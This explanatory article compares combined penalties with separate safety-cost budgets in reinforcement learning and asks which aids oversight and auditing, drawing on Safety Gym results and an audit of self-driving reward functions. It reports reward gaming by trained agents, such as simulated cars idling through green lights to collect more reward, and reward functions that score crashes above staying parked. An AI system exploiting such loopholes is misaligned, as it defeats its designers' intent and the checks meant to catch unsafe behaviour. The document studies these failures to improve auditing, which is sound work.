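# Does keeping safety costs separate from task reward aid oversight and auditing?

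## Two ways to write safety into training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error. After each action, the system receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use the method to train walking robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. The system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action in a given situation. The return is the sum of the rewards from one run of the task. Because chance affects both the policy and the world, training aims to increase the expected return, which is the average over many runs. Later rewards often count for less than earlier ones.

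A system trained only to maximize reward avoids harm only to the extent that harm lowers its reward. Designers can subtract a penalty from the task reward whenever something unsafe happens, so training still uses a single number. Or they can count unsafe events in a separate number, the safety cost, and set a limit on it. Either method can produce a safe robot, but the two may differ considerably in the information they leave for people who oversee it, such as an outside auditor or a colleague who joins a year later and wants to know how many collisions the team considered acceptable.

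### The combined reward and the budget

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe a typical combined reward. A simulated humanoid has to walk as far as it can. It earns reward for forward speed and a bonus for staying alive, and it loses reward for energy use and for the force with which its feet hit the floor. Each term has its own coefficient, and the learner receives the total. With a single safety cost, the scheme comes down to maximizing

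J_r − w·J_c

where J_r is the expected return from the task reward, J_c is the expected total of the safety cost, and w is a fixed penalty, a weight that the designers choose before training and then leave alone.

The separate version has a standard mathematical form, the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A plain Markov decision process is the textbook model of a reinforcement-learning task: a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one situation to the next, and a reward. The constrained kind adds one or more costs, each with a limit. With one cost, the problem is to

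maximize J_r subject to J_c ≤ d.

The limit d is the budget, and people choose it rather than derive it mathematically. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) make this explicit in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they argue for constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements. An example from Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, shows the appeal of constraints. A heating controller earns reward for using little energy, under the constraint that the rooms stay comfortable, so nobody has to work out how many kilowatt-hours a degree of discomfort is worth.

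A budget of this kind limits only the average across runs, so a policy with a budget of one violation per run can commit none in nine runs and ten in the tenth. Eckel and colleagues add that a cap on the total treats one long stay in a forbidden zone the same as several brief incursions that add up to the same time, although the long stay may do more harm. They propose a second measure, based on the longest unbroken string of unsafe steps. Even a separate cost can therefore miss unsafe behavior if its designers chose to count the wrong thing.

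### A courier with three routes

A hypothetical courier robot illustrates the difference. It can take a fast, middle or slow route. Its return represents completed deliveries, and a violation is something such as driving along a crowded pavement. The team allows one violation per shift.

| Route | Return | Violations | Score at penalty 2 | Return times five | Score at penalty 2 after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
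| Fast | 10 | 4 | 2 | 50 | 42 |
| Middle | 8 | 1 | 6 | 40 | 38 |
| Slow | 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 25 |

Under the budget, the fast route is out, and the middle route is the better of the two that remain. A fixed penalty w gives the routes scores of 10 − 4w, 8 − w and 5. The middle route beats the fast one once w exceeds 2/3, and it beats the slow one as long as w stays below 3. Any penalty between 2/3 and 3 therefore leads to the same choice as the budget. (The courier is a kind case in this respect, since in some problems no fixed weight selects the policy that the budget would.)

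Suppose an engineer multiplies the task reward by five for reasons unrelated to safety and leaves the penalty at 2. The fast route now scores 42 and the middle one 38, so the courier goes from one violation per shift to four. Under the budget, the courier still takes the middle route. A fixed penalty would now have to be between 10/3 and 15 to get the same result.

Simulated robots are about as sensitive to the size of the penalty. In one task of *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a penalty of 1 produced policies with massive safety costs, while a penalty of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn reward. Tessler and colleagues tried the same few penalties on six robots whose average motor torque was supposed to stay below 25%. At a penalty of 0.1, the swimmer ended at 32.8% and the humanoid at 28.5%, both over the limit. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, stayed well under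 it at 13.9%, but its return fell from about 2,990 without a penalty to roughly zero. For the four-legged ant, this penalty worked rather well. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues tested 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks and found that the best weight depended heavily on both the task and the safety budget set for it.

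Combining the two numbers also loses information. At a penalty of 1 per violation, a combined score of 6 could mean a return of 10 with four violations, or a return of 6 with none. Someone who sees only a training curve that levels off at 6 can't tell whether the courier is reckless or slower and careful. If the curve then climbs to 7, the courier may have become safer, or it may be delivering more while driving on more pavements.

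*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which urges constraints over fixed penalties, turns this into an argument about accountability. A budget is a true-or-false claim about the trained system, in the units of the cost, whereas a penalty coefficient has no such meaning on its own. The courier team can make the fast route win either by lowering its penalty from 2 to 0.5 or by raising its budget from 1 to 4. Lowering the penalty can pass for routine tuning, but raising the budget visibly relaxes the limit in the specification.

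That seems right, provided somebody can read the specification and compare it with last month's. The paper's experiments concern optimization and do not test whether reviewers notice a relaxed budget. Ramirez and colleagues also limit their case to non-negotiable requirements. They accept that a penalty may be more suitable when a team merely prefers less of something, because a hard limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem has.

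### How training meets a budget

The common way to train under a budget brings the weight back in. It uses the Lagrangian, a device from constrained optimization:

L = J_r − λ(J_c − d)

The learner changes the policy to raise L. Meanwhile the training program adjusts the weight λ, the multiplier, by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where η is a step size. While the policy is over budget, the multiplier rises and violations cost the learner more. When the policy is under budget, the multiplier falls, though never below zero. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint.

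In the courier example, suppose the multiplier starts at zero with a step size of 0.1, and the courier finds the best route for the current weight in every round. It begins on the fast route, three violations over budget, so the multiplier rises by 0.3 per round, to 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.9. At 0.9 it has passed 2/3, so the courier switches to the middle route, the excess falls to zero, and the multiplier stops changing. When the task reward grows fivefold, 0.9 is too low and the courier goes back to the fast route. Nine rounds later the multiplier has reached 3.6, inside the new range, and the courier returns to the middle route. No one had to retune the weight, but the courier was over budget for those nine rounds.

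Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, state the general rule behind this, which is that scaling the reward by a constant leaves the best policy under the budget unchanged and scales the required multiplier by the same constant. They also show that the transition to the new multiplier can matter in practice. When they trained a simulated robot with its rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, the three runs learned very differently, and in the tenfold case the multiplier had still not settled by the end. Balancing the size of the reward and cost updates removed most of the difference. The same budget therefore still describes what people want after the reward is rescaled, but whether a particular training run meets it depends on tuning and training time.

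Multipliers can also oscillate. Suppose the courier has a budget of two violations, which no route uses exactly. The middle route has one violation, so the multiplier falls while the courier takes it. Once the multiplier drops below 2/3, the courier switches to the fast route and commits four violations, which pushes the multiplier back up. In the long run the courier takes the fast route a third of the time and averages two violations, as the budget allows. But the policy in place when training stops commits either one violation or four. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of their simulated environments, and damped it with extra terms borrowed from control engineering. The problem persists, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another, smoother rule for setting the multiplier.

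A learned multiplier also doesn't guarantee that the final policy keeps to the limit. The method of Tessler and colleagues ended slightly above the 25% torque limit on three of the six robots, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. Spoor and colleagues report some larger misses. On one navigation task with a budget of 10, one of their two update rules finished at an average cost of 27.5. With a budget of 25 on the same task, both rules and the best fixed weight ended over budget. They note that these methods are not designed to enforce limits strictly. Without the stated budgets of 10 and 25, though, a reader could not tell that these results were misses.

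A multiplier does make it easier to find a setting that works. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 values spread over six orders of magnitude, first as fixed penalties and then as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the penalties gave an average of 70%, whereas 15 of the 20 step sizes did. They concede that a finer grid might well contain a penalty that works, but finding it takes more training runs, which are expensive for a large model.

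### Less different inside the optimizer

The two designs are formulated differently but work similarly in the training program. Using a multiplier also produces a weighted sum at every step, r − λc, where r and c are that step's reward and cost and λ is the multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues show that this method reduces to a fixed penalty when the multiplier's step size is zero.

Algorithms differ in how far they keep reward and cost separate. Tessler and colleagues train one network to predict the future total of r − λc, the reward minus the weighted cost, so the two signals are already combined when the network learns from them. Stooke and colleagues use one network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost, because the multiplier λ may change quickly and make a prediction of the combined signal out of date. Both are constrained methods. Unlike methods with a fixed penalty,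 they adjust λ based on the measured cost and a stated budget.

A team with a combined reward can still log the cost separately. The courier team with its penalty of 2 could record violations in their own column and would see the jump from one to four soon after the reward changed. It could also write "no more than one per shift" into its test plan and hold back any policy that failed, without the learner receiving a separate signal. *MC-CPO* (2026), a study of automated tutoring, includes a baseline with some of these features. The designers defined learning-related costs separately, then subtracted them with fixed weights from a reward for student engagement, so the learner worked on a single sum. *MC-CPO* warns that a policy that games this reward can remain the best one whenever engagement outweighs the penalties.

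### Four stages, three questions

Safety costs can therefore be "separate" from task reward at any of four stages. At specification, the designers define the safety cost apart from the task reward, perhaps with a budget. At optimization, the training program uses the cost as a separate signal, for instance to adjust a multiplier. At measurement, someone counts the trained policy's violations, and at reporting, those counts reach other people. Separation at one stage does not guarantee separation at the next. The courier team might train under a budget and then publish only the number of deliveries, while another team might train on a combined reward and publish every violation.

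Whether any of this helps oversight depends on the goal. One goal is a legible safety signal, so that a person looking at the record can see how often the courier broke the rule. Another is auditability, which means that someone outside the team can check the figure. To do that, they need the definition of a violation, the budget, and either the data or the robot. A third is to make safety hard to trade away, both for the learner, which will take the fast route if that scores higher, and for a company that wants more deliveries.

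The answers can differ. An accurate violation log shows how the courier behaves, but leaves the learner as free as before to trade safety for speed. A budget inside a private training run can prevent that trade, but outsiders learn nothing from it. If the delivery manager can raise the budget on request, it constrains the learner but not the company.

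## Safety Gym: separate costs for simulated robots

In November 2019 the AI company OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated obstacle courses where a robot earns reward for a task and runs up a separate cost for touching things it should avoid. Ray and colleagues built it to measure progress on safe training, and in their paper they argued for keeping the cost separate from the reward. In its announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI said it expected developers to one day measure their systems' safety much as they already measured performance, and suggested that governments could use such measures to write standards.

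### The case for a separate cost

In systems engineering, making something safe usually means identifying hazards and keeping the system away from them. A limit expresses that directly, while a penalty expresses it only through a trade-off with the task. Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. The courier team that wants at most one violation per shift can't calculate that it needs a weight between 2/3 and 3 without knowing the reward for every route, which it finds out by training. In OpenAI's example of a self-driving car, people would choose an acceptable collision rate and the training program would find the penalty per collision that achieves it.

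Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed trade-off ignores safety during training. On a real robot, some errors during learning could injure people or break things, and a penalty that eventually produces a careful policy does not limit the damage done before then. The paper presents constraints as the solution to this problem too, which seems too strong. A multiplier rises only after violations have happened, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods with no memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

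Ray and colleagues also conjecture that a list of "don'ts" will transfer between tasks better than a list of "dos". A cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, but a reward for assembling one product is of little help in assembling another. They recommend testing this by keeping the safety requirements, changing the task, and checking whether the robot still meets them, but they did not run the experiment.

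Ray and colleagues also report the objection that constraints only move the problem of alignment, which is getting a system to do what its users intend, to another place. A common alignment failure is a reward function that looks right but leads to behavior nobody wanted, and designers can make the same mistake in a cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgments can also learn costs, so the two approaches are compatible. They add that dividing instructions into dos and don'ts may make the safety part easier to learn.

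Despite the reply, the objection still applies to any particular cost function, since people who forget a hazard when they write a penalty can also forget it when they write a cost. But a separate cost probably makes the omission easier to find, because a reviewer can read a list of forbidden events without having to pick it out of a formula that also rewards speed.

### Robots, hazards and a budget of 25

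Safety Gym has three robots. Point turns and drives on a flat plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each can do one of three tasks: reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of targets. The robot has to avoid marked danger areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The software rearranges the course at the start of every episode, or run, so a robot can't memorize a safe path.

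After every step, Safety Gym returns the task reward and, separately, a cost for each kind of hazard that counts in that environment, plus an overall cost. By default, a cost is 1 if the robot did the unsafe thing on that step and 0 otherwise. Users set the cost budget themselves.

Designers also choose what counts as unsafe. In the easier version of the goal task, the course contains one vase, but hitting it adds no safety cost, so a robot could knock it over in every episode and still record a safety cost of zero.

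The benchmark combines the three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards into 18 environments. Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, or 2.5%. They compared five training methods, running each three times per environment with different random seeds. Two of the methods, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), are standard algorithms that keep each policy update small, and here they maximized task reward alone. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a multiplier. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) calculates its penalty weight from scratch at every update, aiming to stay within the budget throughout training.

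Besides return, the study reports violation and cost rate. Violation is the amount by which the cost per episode exceeds the budget, or zero if the policy stays within it. Return and violation describe the policy at the end of training, while cost rate covers all of training. Cost rate is the total cost divided by the number of steps the robot took, so a run that averaged 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode has a cost rate of 0.025.

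To average over environments, Ray and colleagues divided each figure by PPO's figure in the same environment. If PPO ended at 125 unsafe steps per episode and another method at 50, the other method was 25 over budget where PPO was 100 over, and its violation score is 0.25. The averages over all 18 environments were:

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
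| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods kept costs close to the limit but lost most of the return. They did worst with the Doggo robot, where PPO-Lagrangian earned a normalized return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.054, although both stayed near the cost limit. Unconstrained PPO had taught the same robot to walk and earn reward. Reporting only the costs would have made the constrained Doggo agents look successful.

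### How CPO's failure came to light

CPO is meant to meet a cost limit, but it failed to do so in virtually all of the environments. It earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, and its cost rate was about a third below PPO's. With the Point robot, it matched PPO's return while cutting the violation score to 0.353. Someone who saw only the comparisons with PPO might have thought CPO was the best of the five methods.

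A combined score could easily have hidden this. If a reader ranks the methods by return minus some weight times violation, CPO beats TRPO-Lagrangian on the table's averages whenever that weight is below about 0.79. The ranking depends on a weight unrelated to the budget. Ray and colleagues avoid this by ranking every policy that meets the budget above every policy that exceeds it, and comparing return and cost rate only among the policies that meet it.

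The result contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, which found that CPO kept to constraints better than a Lagrangian method. Joshua Achiam, the 2017 paper's first author, also co-wrote the Safety Gym study, so the contrary result came from one of CPO's own developers. Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors in CPO's updates, and infer that their environments are harder than those in earlier tests. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 version used, and they warn that their hand-tuning may not show any of the methods at its best.

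CPO received the safety cost as a separate signal during training but still exceeded its limit. Comparing a count of its unsafe steps with the published limit revealed the failure. A tester can make that count for any policy, and the table includes one for PPO, which never received the cost.

### What the study leaves out

The study's main gap is that it didn't train any robots on a combined reward with a carefully chosen penalty. The rewards for PPO and TRPO contained no safety information, so the experiment compares training with a safety cost to training without one. It doesn't show whether a separate cost works better than a good combined reward. Ray and colleagues base their claim that fixed penalties work badly on earlier studies and on their argument about checking the penalty in advance.

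The experiments also merged the hazards into a single cost for training and evaluation, although the software reports a cost for each kind. The merged cost is 1 on any step with unsafe contact, so a robot that enters a danger area and hits a gremlin on the same step adds only 1. In the button task, a policy could reach the cost limit of 25 entirely by hitting gremlins or entirely by pressing wrong buttons, and the published figures would be the same. *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) criticizes the field for concentrating on single constraints when real tasks often have several that conflict. A car, for instance, has to avoid collisions and maintain a buffer around itself.

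Cost rate can also hide dangerous periods of training. If a robot averages 200 unsafe steps per episode for the first tenth of training and 5 after that, its average over the whole run is 24.5, just within the budget. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a very long run can average away early harm, and that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. They still prefer the measure because it includes every unsafe step and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths.

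Eckel and colleagues designed their measure of unbroken unsafe stretches partly to fill this gap. They average it separately over the first, middle and last third of training, so later improvement doesn't hide early unsafe behavior. Cost rate is still used, and *SHAPO* (2026) reports it as Ray and colleagues defined it, with a stricter budget of 10.

### Can a single reward be safe enough?

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) come closer to the missing comparison in *ROSARL*. They object that a constraint requires designers to specify a second signal when a better reward might be enough, and they ask how large a penalty must be for safety to come first regardless of the task reward. In their setting, every run ends when the robot reaches a goal or an unsafe state. They define a policy as safe if no other policy is less likely to end in an unsafe state.

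Their answer is the Minmax penalty. The reward for entering an unsafe state has to be lower than

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C}

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D is the longest time that any policy takes to finish, on average. C measures how much the robot's choices affect its chance of avoiding an unsafe end, and runs from 1, when actions always have their intended effect, towards 0 as chance takes over.

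Suppose the reward for each step is between −1 and 0, and the slowest policy takes 100 steps on average to finish. If C is 1, the threshold is −100, and any harsher penalty outweighs what the robot could gain by crashing early instead of taking the longest safe route. If two policies may differ by only ten percentage points in their chance of a crash, C is 0.1 and the threshold becomes −1,000.

D and C are hard to work out for a realistic task. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a later poster on the same project, gives upper and lower bounds for the penalty and shows that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does so efficiently in every case. The poster's algorithm therefore approximates the penalty using estimates that many learning algorithms already make of how much future reward to expect from each situation. It keeps track of the highest and lowest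 of these estimates, and when the robot enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward for that step with the lowest minus the highest.

This scheme doesn't require anyone to choose a weight. If the task reward were five times larger, the estimates would grow and so would the penalty based on them, which addresses the fault that sent the courier back to the fast route. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) emphasize that the method works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

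For their main comparison, Nangue Tasse and colleagues modified a Safety Gym task in which the Point robot drives to a series of goals, so that touching a hazard ended the episode. They ran TRPO with the learned penalty, plain TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO ten times each, with a budget of zero for the two constrained methods. The other three methods learned risky policies that earned high returns on short trips and often hit a hazard. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, with somewhat lower returns.

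This is good evidence that safety doesn't always need its own signal during optimization, though the test favors the penalty in some ways. The team also ran the constrained methods with the usual budget of 25, but when the first contact ends the episode, a robot can't incur a cost above 1, so that budget doesn't restrict it. A budget of zero does, but the multiplier can then only rise, and the outcome may depend mostly on how quickly it rises. In the original task, a robot can pass through a danger area and carry on, so the theory behind the penalty no longer applies. The learned penalty still led to safer exploration than the constrained methods in that task, but the robot struggled to earn reward.

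The method helps less with oversight. People still have to specify which states are unsafe, and in the original task the program applies its penalty whenever Safety Gym's separate cost is above zero. The evidence that the method works also comes from a separate count, the failure rate, and the reckless policies look better when judged by return alone.

A learned penalty also sets no limit on how often the agent may fail. Under the Minmax definition, a policy is safe if it fails as rarely as the environment allows, which may still be often. Nangue Tasse and colleagues placed a simulated agent next to lava in a small grid world and sometimes replaced its chosen move with a random one. The more often they did this, the more often the agent ended up in the lava, even with the learned penalty. A limit of one failure in a hundred runs could rule out some of those policies, even if no available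 policy failed less often.

In the 2024 poster, the team reasonably criticizes earlier work for using large limits such as 25, because a method that aims for 25 unsafe steps per episode isn't trying to minimize them. Publishing a budget lets critics dispute it, though it doesn't make the budget a good one.

### Building the budget into the reward

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, also train on a single number, but theirs depends on the cost budget. A second network predicts the remaining cost in an episode. The program adds this to the cost so far and multiplies the task reward by a weight that depends on the total. With their settings and a budget of 25, the weight stays close to 1 until the expected total reaches the low twenties, then falls to about 0.67 at 24, zero at 25, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. A robot on course to exceed its budget is therefore penalized for making progress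 on the task.

They tested the method on six Safety Gym environments, with three runs in each. It kept the average cost close to 25, much as PPO-Lagrangian did, and earned more reward. CPO again went well over the limit. This combined reward differs from a fixed penalty because the designers still define a separate cost, state a limit and plot cost separately from return. The signals are combined only inside the learner, so a reader can check the result in the same way as for a constrained method.

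Some of what happens inside the learner would still interest a reviewer, such as how the budget changes during training, which the headline figure of 25 does not show. The budget starts at 50 and falls to 25 over the first 50 rounds, or 1.5 million of the 10 million steps. Zhang and Guo explain that a strict limit at the start can stop the robot from exploring enough to learn the task.

Multiplying a reward by a negative weight can also reverse what it encourages. In the goal tasks, a robot can earn negative reward by moving away from the goal, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes of Safety Gym's successor. The negative weight makes that reward positive, so a robot over its cost budget could gain by retreating. Zhang and Guo describe the intended effect only for positive rewards. Their results suggest that the reversal did little harm in the tasks they tried, but someone could find it only by reading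 the formula, because the cost and return curves would not show it.

### Safety-Gymnasium and later results

Safety Gym depended on a software library that received no updates after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym in *Safety-Gymnasium*, adding new robots, tasks for several robots at once and tasks in which a robot sees only through a camera. New constraints include a speed limit for robots that earn reward by running fast. The team tested 16 algorithms across 54 environments and released the data so that others could check the analysis.

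The shared benchmark makes results easier to compare, within limits. Ji and colleagues adjusted the Point and Car robots to stop them from oscillating too much, so 2019 scores and recent scores under the same task name come from slightly different robots. *SB-TRPO* points out that the cost scale depends on the task. One unit may stand for contact with a hazard in one environment and for breaking a speed limit in another, so a budget of 25 is meaningful only together with the definition of the cost it limits.

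Constrained methods still miss their safety limits, and reporting cost separately from reward shows this. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two constrained methods, PCPO and IPO, earned higher returns than the paper's new algorithm on goal and button tasks but failed to find a policy within the cost limit of 25. CPO had a similar result in 2019.

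*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also provides some evidence on fixed weights. It covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and, like Ray and colleagues, checks the cost limit before comparing rewards. In the task where the Car robot presses buttons, a version of the method with a fixed weight either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward, which fits the argument that the right weight is hard to know in advance. Retuning doesn't always help. In the larger tutoring experiments of *MC-CPO*, changing the penalty a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 5, made no difference to the outcome.

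*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, October 2026) mixes the two designs by training the learner on a single reward and using a separate cost count to set how much safety matters in it. The method subtracts a penalty from the task reward based on how likely the next violation is and how soon it would come. This prediction doesn't cover how many violations might follow, so it can't be compared with a budget. The method therefore uses the actual cost of recent episodes to raise or lower a multiplier on the penalty.

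Simsir and colleagues compared this method with several others on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using a cost budget of 25 and six runs per task. It achieved a higher return and a lower cost than every rival on the two tasks that involve driving in a circle, but other methods did better with two of the walking robots, Ant and Hopper. The researchers also tried leaving the reward alone and applying the penalty later, when the program ranks possible actions. This made training unstable and sharply reduced returns on two of three tasks, but on the half-cheetah task it kept returns higher while staying near the cost limit. The best stage at which to combine the penalty with the reward seems to depend on the task. They also prove a bound on the average cost that the multiplier receives over training, but caution that it guarantees nothing about a particular policy or episode.

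Their comparison also served as a small audit. Simsir and colleagues found that the public code for ALGD, one of the rival methods, trained on an additional term that the ALGD paper did not describe. When they removed the term, the method learned nothing useful. They kept it in and reported the discrepancy. Separate curves for return and cost could not have revealed the extra term, because they show what a policy does, not the objective it was trained on.

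## An audit of published reward functions for self-driving cars

An auditor can also start from the training objective and work out what behavior it would reward, without running a policy. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) did this for self-driving cars. The researchers reviewed 19 of other people's papers on reinforcement learning for driving and picked ten for close study. Each of the ten used a single number as the reward, usually a sum of terms for speed, lane-keeping, collisions and the like. For nine of them, the researchers could calculate what a crash would score. In the tenth, the simulated cars apparently couldn't collide.

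### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues applied eight checks to the reward functions. The first was for reward shaping, which is extra reward for behavior that the designers expect to help, such as staying in the center of the lane. Shaping can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy scores best. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. Of the ten papers that the researchers studied closely, eight used it, and none of those eight separated the shaping reward from the reward for outcomes the designers actually wanted. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the two separately and reporting both totals, so that readers can tell whether a high-scoring policy drives well or only earns shaping reward.

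Another check is whether a trained car's bad habits raise its score. The auditor scores a trip that includes the habit, then scores the same trip without it. If the trip with the habit scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole. The audit found no disastrous loopholes, perhaps because the designers had already removed them through tuning. However, *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear loophole in the reward for Roach, a popular driving system. Roach's reward function rewards cars for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Some cars learned to sit through the short green phase and collect more reward at the next red.

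Knox and colleagues also listed outcomes that a driving reward should cover, including fuel use, passenger experience and obedience to the law. They judged that all ten functions missed at least one, though they call this exercise highly subjective. Three further checks, which only raise warnings, look for two terms that count the same outcome, weights tuned by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions. All eight teams that explained their design process to the researchers had adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

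### A crash, a parked car and a completed trip

The main results come from the two remaining checks, which compare scores for whole trips. Knox and colleagues imagined one car that drives well until it crashes halfway, one that stays parked, and one that arrives safely. They assumed that anyone with a stake would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain collision, so a sound reward function should score the parked car higher than the crashing car.

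In the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the car earns 1 point per meter of progress and 0.05 for each km/h it gains. It loses 2 points for moving fully into the opposite lane and, on the damage scale that Knox and colleagues use, 0.00002 for a total wreck. On a one-kilometer route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, veers into the other lane and crashes at the halfway mark scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a parked car scores 0. The penalty for a total wreck equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimeter of progress, so almost the only deterrent to crashing is the reward the car would lose on the rest of the route.

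Knox and colleagues calculated these scores for five of the tasks:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the original CARLA paper | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving from camera images | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

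Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash above the parked car. One of the seven came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge it by real-world standards. Excluding it leaves six of eight.

The causes differed. In the camera-based task, a car doing 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second and loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, so the last 0.2 seconds of driving before the collision earn enough to offset the penalty. In the task with a motion planner, the parked car does worst because it keeps losing points for not moving at the desired speed.

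### How often may the car crash?

Two functions passed the test. For each of them, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before it would score better by staying parked. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with every other trip ending in a crash halfway, and let G be the total score of a trip. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

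One of the two functions trains a car to cross an intersection. It gives 1 point for getting across, and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and so scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that waits out the 20-second time limit loses 0.01 a hundred times and scores −1. Therefore

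p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.8349

The car can crash on about one attempt in six and still match the score of a parked car. To convert this rate into a distance, the researchers divided the probability of a successful crossing, p, by the probability of a crash, 1 − p. This gives about five successful crossings per crash, to which they added 0.5 for the crossing cut short by the crash. Each crossing is about 0.02 km long, so the threshold is one crash per 0.11 km.

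For comparison, they took US crash rates from the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), in which drivers aged 16 and 17 crash most often per mile. They multiplied that rate by 37 to estimate the rate for a legally drunk driver of the same age. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, with a threshold of 1.02 km per crash, would still score driving above parking for a car that crashed up to 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

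The comparison is rough because the human figures count police-reported crashes on all kinds of road, while the intersection car does nothing but make one risky turn. Still, the difference is a factor of 2,000, so the comparison could be quite inaccurate without changing the conclusion.

The threshold measures how often a car can crash before the reward function ranks it below a car that does nothing. It doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. That may be far less often than the threshold allows, because each crash still subtracts 10 points from the car's reward.

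### What the papers left out

The trade-off between safety and progress depends on settings outside the reward formula. The intersection paper raises the time limit from 20 seconds to 60 when obstacles block the car's view, so a car that stays parked loses 3 points. If a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds, the same calculation gives a threshold of one crash per 47 meters, even though the reward weights have not changed.

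An auditor therefore needs the whole problem description, and only one of the ten papers supplied it. Each of the others omitted or was unclear about at least part of the reward function, the rules for ending a trip, the length of a time step, or the discount, which sets how much less later rewards count. Knox and colleagues got most of the missing details by writing to the authors. A company with no duty to document its training objectives might not answer such a request.

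Some authors didn't know the answers either. One first author, whose paper was on highway driving, couldn't say how much simulated time a step represented, so the auditors assumed 30 steps per second. The car gets 1 point per step at top speed and loses 10 for a collision, so it makes up the penalty in a third of a second at 30 steps per second but would need ten seconds at one step per second. The auditors' verdict is the same at either step rate, because under their other assumptions the crash still scores higher than staying off the road.

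The audit has weaknesses. It ignores discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Knox and colleagues did not examine the other nine papers in the same detail, and only suggest that a similar proportion would fail. They also print a crash score of −515.71 for the strictest function, but the reward formula in their appendix gives about −2,342, and only that second figure leads to the published threshold. Readers can catch this mistake because the audit sets out every term and assumption.

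### Cars that never move

One argument for lenient penalties is that harsh ones can stop a car from learning to drive. The intersection function's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to meet the drunk teenager's standard of roughly 2,000 km per crash. An untrained car crashes constantly, so under that penalty it would soon learn to stay parked. *DriveMind* (2025) describes the same problem with much milder penalties. Rewards that only punished collisions produced cars that hardly moved, and a fuller reward with large safety penalties produced overly cautious driving.

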